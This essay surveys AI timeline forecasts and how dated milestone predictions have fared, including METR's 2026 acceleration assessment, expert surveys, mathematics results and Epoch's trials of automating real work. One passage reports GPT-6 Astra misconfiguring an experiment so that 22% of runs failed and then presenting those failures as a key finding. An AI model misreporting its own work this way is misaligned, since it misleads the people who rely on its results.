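The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moves dates later to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet, which had worked well with the 2025 model. Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder sooner than Lifland does, and the AI Futures Project attributes much of the remaining difference to intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is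 leading there by 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

From August, the group's dates assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. A pause or new regulation would therefore delay the milestones without showing that the forecasts were wrong.

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the group brought its forecasts forward sharply, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

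Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. The group then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
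|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each extra point of capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
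| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method gave a later date when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because the remaining runs were accelerating less steeply.

All six forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

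The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be, because several of them use data from Anthropic and the 1.7 comes from a single assessment. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficult the tests were, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration of 1.1, its effect would be only 1.08, which would remove most of the reason for the revision. If it caused the same share of an acceleration of 2.9, its effect would be about 2.5, and the new dates might be too late.

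Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes the reasons for thinking that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

Other forecasters also moved their dates forward, though not always as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people overreacted to METR's report, since many of its findings matched what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

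### Milestones that AI companies set for themselves

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second goal is close to milestone E in the worked example, and its date falls after the AI Futures Project's latest date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

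The word "intern" suggests someone who does useful work under supervision, but the work of human interns varies widely. One might run experiments a colleague designed, while another spends a summer on their own question. The goal included no requirements for task length, success rate, or how much of a researcher's time the intern could take up. OpenAI could therefore reasonably say it had met the goal with an AI that another company would still call a coding assistant.

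The internal figures that Naam used came out in November, two months after the intern was due. They are a better test of the goal than the job title, because they measure how long a task OpenAI's models can handle in the company's own research. Naam found those tasks far shorter than METR's trend would suggest. Short tasks could still be enough for an intern whose supervisor checks in several times a day, so the figures don't settle whether OpenAI reached its goal. They are stronger evidence against the idea that an automated researcher is close.

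Anthropic has published a measurement instead of a deadline. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if those ratings were perfect, the percentage would depend on how Anthropic divides up its work. If Claude led hundreds of small experiments while people chose the direction of the whole programme, Claude's share would be much larger if projects were counted equally than if they were weighted by importance.

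| Milestone or measure | Who judges it | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | Nobody directly; forecasters infer what a company would prefer | What evidence would show that a company would make the trade |
| Time horizon (METR) | METR, on tasks it selects | Which horizon corresponds to automated research |
| Research intern, September 2026 (OpenAI) | OpenAI | Task length, reliability and supervision |
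| Automated researcher, March 2028 (OpenAI) | OpenAI | Whether people still choose the research questions |
| Share of research led by Claude (Anthropic) | Anthropic's models | How to weigh different pieces of work, and how much direction people can give before Claude is no longer leading |

The AI Futures Project's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures, which gave late 2027, also depends on the assumed curve. If the automated share was 1% in February and 26% in August, a steady monthly rise in percentage points would bring it to 90% around December 2027. An S-shaped curve, slow at first and fastest in the middle, would bring it there around February 2027. Two data points are not enough to tell which curve is right. Even at 90%, a company might still be far from a Superhuman AI Researcher if the remaining 10% consists of the decisions that the rest of the work depends on.

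## How dated milestone forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score the AI Futures Project's dates for an automated researcher, most of which fall in 2027. But AI researchers have for years predicted dates for smaller milestones, and enough of those dates have passed to show where forecasters tend to go wrong.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran with colleagues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which 352 researchers answered in 2016 (21% of those contacted). The second, in 2022, had around 700 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which was answered in autumn 2023 by 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year.

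The surveys asked when AI tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. A task can therefore be feasible before anyone has done it, which makes the forecasts harder to score. In 2023, each respondent got four of 39 tasks and gave three estimates for each, with every estimate pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

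In 2016, respondents expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027, working in retail by 2031, writing a bestseller by 2049 and performing surgery by 2053. In 2023, respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and write a song that listeners could not tell from a new song by a popular musician. They expected it to be 17 years before AI could wire a new house, 22 before it could prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and 27 before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics.

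The surveys also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about the full automation of labour.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | Around 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The difference remains after allowing for HLMI being further away. The wait for HLMI fell by about a third, whereas one year is only a tenth of the wait for a task ten years away. Respondents evidently did not work out their HLMI dates by adding up milestones like these.

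### Why full automation came decades after HLMI

Grace and colleagues defined full automation as they defined HLMI, but with "occupation" in place of "task". An occupation consists mostly of tasks, so full automation should follow HLMI almost at once. Yet respondents to the 2023 survey put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys.

The researchers do not know why. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents answered the other question after several about particular jobs, including one in which they named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking of a hard case first may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or predicted when firms would adopt the machines,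 despite instructions not to.

The question format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and their answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Neither format is known to be more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

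Other changes in wording make surprisingly little difference. In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked machine learning researchers about machines that could do "every or almost every task" that people do. This is an easier target than HLMI, but the even-chance date was 2060, only one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. Changing tasks to occupations, by contrast, moved the date by decades. The date also moved by 13 years in the year that GPT-4 and many rival chatbots came out. Someone comparing two surveys should check the questions before concluding that opinion has changed.

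### Scoring the 2016 tasks

Levermore (2023) checked the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey in February 2023. Because "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the work, Levermore counted a task as feasible within 5.5 years if someone had publicly done it within 6.5 years. Ten tasks met this test, and the forecasts implied about nine.

The table shows some of the hits, misses and disputed cases. Its dates come from respondents who named a year for each probability, so they can differ from the combined dates above.

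| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Done by February 2023 |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 2021 | Done by February 2023 |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Done by February 2023, early |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2026 | Done by February 2023, early |
| Generate a video from a photograph | 2026 | Done by February 2023, early |
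| Win at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Win at Atari games after 20 minutes of training | 2021 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | Around the end of 2021 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Win at *StarCraft* | 2021 | Disputed: Levermore first counted it as done, then as not done |
| Explain its own game play concisely | 2026 | Disputed: Levermore first counted it as not done, then as done |
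| Generate and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Partly done in 2026: AI proved such theorems, but people posed most of the problems |

Two kinds of error nearly cancelled out in the total. Of the eight tasks given at least an even chance of being feasible within 5.5 years, only four had been achieved; the three games and the laundry had not. Six tasks with a median forecast of ten years had already been achieved, mostly ones involving language, code, sound or images. Levermore likewise concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

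Levermore also computed a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Someone who knew that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, but not which ones, could have given every task a 31% chance and scored 0.31 × 0.69, also about 0.21. The researchers' knowledge of individual tasks therefore did little to improve their score on this test. Levermore's method was harsh on them, since it generally rounded probabilities down to the nearest figure they had given.

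Levermore's verdicts were partly subjective, and changing the two disputed ones worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Such disputes can involve fine distinctions. In a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, one reader described a chess game in which ChatGPT explained its moves until it began to make impossible ones, but still thought it had the skill of explaining.

The scoring is also becoming outdated. Only nine of the median forecast dates had passed when Levermore checked, but 28 had passed by the summer of 2026, ten years after the survey.

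### Steinhardt's contest and the persuasion tournament

Forecasts of test scores are easier to judge. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks, and he reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). For June 2022, the forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Their predictions were closer on the other two benchmarks, which tested vision. The best score was slightly above the forecast for recognising actions in videos and slightly below it for recognising images altered to fool AI.

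The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known when it was written. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened in AI. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

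| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, but both groups clearly underestimated how fast the models would improve.

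The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but even it did not clearly beat the trend. This is partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Still, the result is a reason to compare experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks with the trend.

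### The mathematics results of 2026

The most recent test comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Past rates did not suggest this would happen. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning half would still be open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, the chance of resolving a given problem within six months is 1 − 2^(−0.5/100), or about 0.35%. The expected number of solutions among 100 problems is therefore about 0.35, and the actual number was about 90 times higher.

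Several groups had made forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI released a solution to another, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

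| Forecasters | Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI can solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Even chance by 2050 | 2026 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves one, or substantially helps, by 2030 | 20.4% | Proofs in 2026; no prize decision yet |
| Superforecasters, 2025 | The same | 20.5% | The same |
| Metaculus forecasters, mid-2026 | AI solves one on its own and a journal publishes the result | December 2035 | Proofs in 2026; question still open when last checked |
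| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | Someone proves the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s | November 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters, November 2026 | The same | 2035 | November 2026 |

The expert panel and the superforecasters belong to the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered these questions in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the experts' figure for 2040 as 60%. The fourth row of the table comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). That row is weak evidence of what informed people expected because the question had only 17 forecasters.

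Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts up to date. Someone thinking about the question in the week before the announcement would probably have given a date before 2035, but not one as early as 2026. Mathematicians were also surprised. In October, OpenAI had published a weaker result, which rules out exceptions to the hypothesis in part of the region where they might lie. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote of having considered such a result "complete science fiction".

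The LEAP forecasts are harder to judge because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains how these rules affected his answers. He gave only 2% for 2027, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He was influenced by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

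Mayland's 2% will probably earn him an excellent score, but it mainly predicts how long a committee will take. The 20% that others gave for 2030 could also partly reflect the prize rules, as Mayland acknowledges. If a journal published one of the proofs in 2027, the Clay Mathematics Institute could accept it in 2029 at the earliest, and it took seven years with the Poincaré conjecture. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, defended its "unhurried" evaluation and said that people still had to reach a rigorous understanding of the Riemann proof. LEAP's forecasters could therefore have seriously underestimated AI and still score well.

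The 2023 survey has no such rule, so its forecast of 27 years is the clearest miss. The same respondents expected AI to be able to wire a house ten years before it could solve a problem of this kind. They probably judged difficulty by what people find hard. Mayland calls this risk Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines may do well at what people find difficult and badly at what people find easy, such as moving objects around.

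### Whether the errors run in one direction

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress on benchmarks and mathematics. They have tended to overestimate progress on physical tasks, but the evidence for this is thinner. Of the three robotics tasks in the 2016 survey, respondents gave only laundry an even chance of being feasible by the time Levermore checked. The other two, assembling any LEGO set and beating a human over five kilometres, had median forecasts of 2026.

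Outside AI, the persuasion tournament's forecasts for climate technology were too optimistic. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. Like robots, such equipment needs factories, money and permits, but robots can also improve through software updates.

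Forecasts about driverless taxis are closer to AI and can soon be checked. These taxis made about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 7.3% for 2027, while Mayland gave 2.2%, reasoning that companies must expand city by city and satisfy new regulators each time.

Predictions by prominent people have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known ones by September, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five is a small sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which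 are probably bolder than most.

A forecaster therefore can't correct a map of milestones by moving every date in the same direction. When Levermore tried this on the 2016 forecasts, multiplying every wait by 1.5 worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Correcting each research area separately makes more sense. On the example map, this would bring forward the parts of automated research (E) whose results a computer can check, and delay the robot in unfamiliar homes (D). But the record covers one decade, and the correction would fail if robotics advanced as suddenly as mathematics did in 2026.

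### Forecasts of AGI itself

These results don't directly show who is right about AGI. Forecasters can be tested on dozens of milestones, but AGI arrives at most once, under whichever definition people accept. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. Even after that question closes, a single outcome will be little help in judging which estimate was better.

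Until AGI arrives, scoring forecasts of it will also favour people who predicted late dates, even if those dates are badly wrong. A forecast of 2025 has already failed, but a forecast of 2080 cannot fail until AGI arrives or 2080 passes.

The persuasion tournament has so far given little support for trusting the AGI dates of people who forecast milestones well. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their views on long-term risks to humanity and found correlations close to zero. The long-term questions were about risks rather than AGI dates, and with only 38 results, the institute could not separate skill from luck very well. Participants' accuracy on questions that close in 2030 may be more informative.

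A long run of forecast revisions in one direction would suggest that forecasters are too slow to respond to new evidence, because people who use all the evidence they have should not be able to predict which way their own forecast will move next. The surveys' date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and another 13 years earlier in 2023. Metaculus's date for its stronger definition of general AI has also moved earlier over the past year. But a few revisions in the same direction can easily happen by chance, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later.

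People can also revise their forecasts too far. Mowshowitz describes a market on whether anyone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, before 2028. Its price rose from 5% to above 50% within about a week of the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the rise an overreaction.

### Surprises are easier to remember

Someone who collects examples from the news will conclude that forecasters are worse than they are, because they will find many forecasts that missed a surprising result and almost none that correctly gave a milestone low odds. People remember the Riemann hypothesis because hardly anyone expected a proof so soon, but few will remember Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. In it, 75 forecasters gave a 0.8% chance that AI would do so before July 2025, and it did not.

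Results can also be selected before they are announced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the 372 problems on which OpenAI announced results in October 2026. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on about 9%. It described 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. This is still an extraordinary achievement. But someone who predicted in September that the model would fully solve one in 20 of the problems OpenAI tried would have been nearly right, and might still have looked hopelessly pessimistic if judged later on a famous problem among the 234.

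Naming a milestone in advance prevents people from selecting it after the fact. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that after earlier results it was reasonable to ask whether AI was just solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He says the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it as a warning sign more often than any other problem.

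Forecasters can go further by fixing a list of questions in advance and scoring every one, as Levermore did with the 2016 tasks. Forecasts in large collections look more accurate than the famous cases. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though the forecasts were systematically biased in some important areas. Some of them looked only hours ahead, however, so the result is little evidence of how accurate forecasts are for AI milestones several years away.

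The choice of milestones can still bias the result. All four AI outcomes in the persuasion tournament's table were based on tests with agreed scoring, and three of those tests covered mathematics or academic knowledge, where AI has since improved quickly. If the organisers had asked about four household chores instead, the same forecasters might have appeared too optimistic.

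## Why passing milestones may not show how near AGI is

Even a forecaster who dated every milestone correctly might not know how much of the route to AGI remained. In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice revisited the map from the 2009 workshop and estimated how much of it AI had covered. They judged that advances in video games called 43.75% of the map into question, and that better language models arguably brought the total to more than half. In a footnote, they warned that it would be equally extreme to treat these figures as realistic indicators of progress toward human-level AI or to dismiss them entirely.

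The figures measure area on a diagram, and they probably come from counting squares on a grid, since 43.75% is seven sixteenths. General video-game learning covers a lot of the diagram because it stretches across every stage of child development. Nilsson's employment test, which requires one system to be able to learn any of thousands of jobs, takes up only the far corner. If the organisers had drawn that corner larger, the same advances would have covered a smaller share of the diagram.

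Counting milestones has the same problem. In the earlier example, forecasters expect lasting memory (A) in 2028, month-long projects (B) in 2029, learning an unfamiliar job (C) in 2030, automated research (E) in 2032 and a robot in unfamiliar homes (D) in 2038. In 2030, AI will have passed three of the five milestones, or 60%. Four years will have passed since 2026, which is 67% of the six years to AGI if AGI requires only E, but 33% of the 12 years if it also requires D. The share of milestones passed would match the share of the time to AGI that has passed only if every milestone took equally long and the list left nothing out.

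### Passing a test without the ability behind it

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay published on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a future system with the same design as OpenAI's o3 model but much greater competence. Language models at the time were at best mediocre at chess. The imagined system can search the web and run code, so when someone asks it to play, it downloads a chess engine and beats any human. If a map of milestones toward AGI included chess as a sign of long-range planning, this system would pass, but observers would learn nothing about its ability to plan.

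A model's training data may also include a lot of information about a test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined this with the card game *Slay the Spire*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so the training data probably included plenty of advice about it. The researchers therefore also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, although the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Top human players win about 85% and 95%, respectively. Training on advice about the original evidently doesn't fully explain the models' success.

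How a system passes a milestone matters to a forecaster who uses that milestone to predict another, though it doesn't matter to someone who just wants a chess opponent. On the example map, a system that passed A by searching its old notes might be no better at unfamiliar jobs. In that case, anyone who relied on the arrow from A to C would expect C too soon.

Forecasters can easily overuse the argument that passing a milestone may not show how near AGI is. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that people raise the bar whenever AI reaches a human skill, and that GPT-4.5 attracted little attention when it passed the Turing test in 2025. Someone who discounts every milestone after AI passes it could never recognise AGI. Forecasters can guard against this by stating in advance which ability a test should reveal and by naming a second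 task that requires the same ability. For *Slay the Spire*, the sequel served as that second task.

### Training for a published target

Once a milestone has a public test, developers can train for it. GDPval, an OpenAI test, contains realistic tasks from 44 occupations, which hundreds of experts helped write. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* says that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the test came out, while AI's effects on the economy remained small.

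Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, has extended GDPval and publishes scores on both versions.

| Model | Published GDPval | Mercor's extended version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

All five models do worse on the extended version, possibly because it is harder. But Fable 5 comes last on the published test and first on the extended one, and extra difficulty alone would not obviously account for that change in order. One possible explanation is that some developers trained more heavily on tasks like the published ones. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that existing tests fall short, so an independent replication would be useful.

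Training for a test can also produce the ability the test is meant to measure. A student who prepares for a broad enough exam learns the subject, and a model that could do any task GDPval's writers might think of could do much of the work of 44 occupations. This is less likely with a narrow test or a fixed set of questions. Evaluators can keep the tasks secret, as in the checkable version of B, and replace them regularly.

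### Steps that nobody has listed

A map can show only the obstacles its makers know about. Cremer and Whittlestone expect poorly understood milestones to split into several smaller ones as research continues. New research may also reveal missing arrows, and a milestone that seemed unimportant could then turn out to be a canary.

Metaculus's stronger list of conditions for general AI, for example, includes nothing about learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, and the results suggest that AI struggles to improve this way. A forecaster who watched only Metaculus's conditions could see AI meet nearly all of them without noticing this weakness.

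Forecasters can add time for unlisted steps, as the AI Futures Project did in 2025, but a map can also include steps that AI can skip. The experts Cremer interviewed named conscious perception among the limits of deep learning. AI systems have since proved major theorems, although nobody has shown that they are conscious. Unnecessary steps make AGI look too far away, so a forecaster who thinks only about missing steps will tend to predict dates that are too late.

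### The first-step fallacy

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), gives examples of systems that people called steps towards general AI, including the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called this the "first-step fallacy". The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum with true AI at the end, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

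A monkey could climb taller and taller trees and meet every milestone, but landing on the Moon requires something other than climbing. Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle in AI was common sense, and Mitchell agreed in 2021 that it was still a barrier.

GPT-3 no longer fits the argument well. Developers got from GPT-3 to the systems that proved theorems in 2026 largely by extending the same approach, with larger networks, more data and then reinforcement learning. By contrast, Deep Blue's engineers built it for chess, and little of their work carried over to GPT-3. A forecaster can therefore ask whether the method that passed one milestone also helped with the next. Ten milestones passed with one method are better evidence of a continuous path than ten passed with unrelated methods. They still don't guarantee an eleventh, because the method might lack something that only the eleventh requires.

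### Maps that go out of date

Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought that a decade of progress had made the 2009 map less relevant, and AI now advances much faster. In the spring of 2026, two leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive tasks. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to the newsletter Latent Space. If a workshop had drawn a new map that spring, its participants might well have put those tasks near the far end.

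Scenario network mapping partly addresses this problem, since a group can replace one small piece of a network without redrawing the rest. That is enough if the surprise affects only one milestone. But the ARC-AGI-3 result also concerns an arrow between milestones. If AI can master unfamiliar tasks without lasting memory, the group should reconsider whether C depends on A, and perhaps whether AGI requires A at all. The whole group would need to discuss those questions, and getting 15 or 20 experts back together takes time.

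An organisation could update the evidence more often than the map, for instance by keeping the same arrows for a year but rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever a company releases a major model.

### Test scores and actual work

Epoch AI has done something like this with its own jobs. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand some of his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described a larger trial. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

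The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to a person's work. Epoch could leave a task to AI only if the work met all of them, and it would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

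For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on Epoch's tasks in November. None met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean being 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier ones first. Finishing tasks is also far from proportional to meeting requirements. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all ten is that probability raised to the tenth power.

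| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On these assumptions, a model could improve a great deal while finishing almost no additional tasks, and then finish most of them after a few more improvements. A weak record on real work is therefore good evidence of what AI can do today but poor evidence that automation is far off. Epoch has already dropped one task, basic chart-making, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

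There is a similar gap in freelance work, although AI's scores have risen rapidly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete paid projects to a standard that a client would accept, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. In July 2026, Fable 5 completed 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

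Better tools account for part of that rise. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second AI agent that criticises the work like a demanding client before the first agent revises it. A reader commenting on the post by Hong and colleagues points out that GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects, although it scored 57% on a test of ten mental abilities (apparently the AGI scale of Hendrycks and colleagues). Treating the 57% as the share of work that AI could do would have been far too optimistic.

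### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

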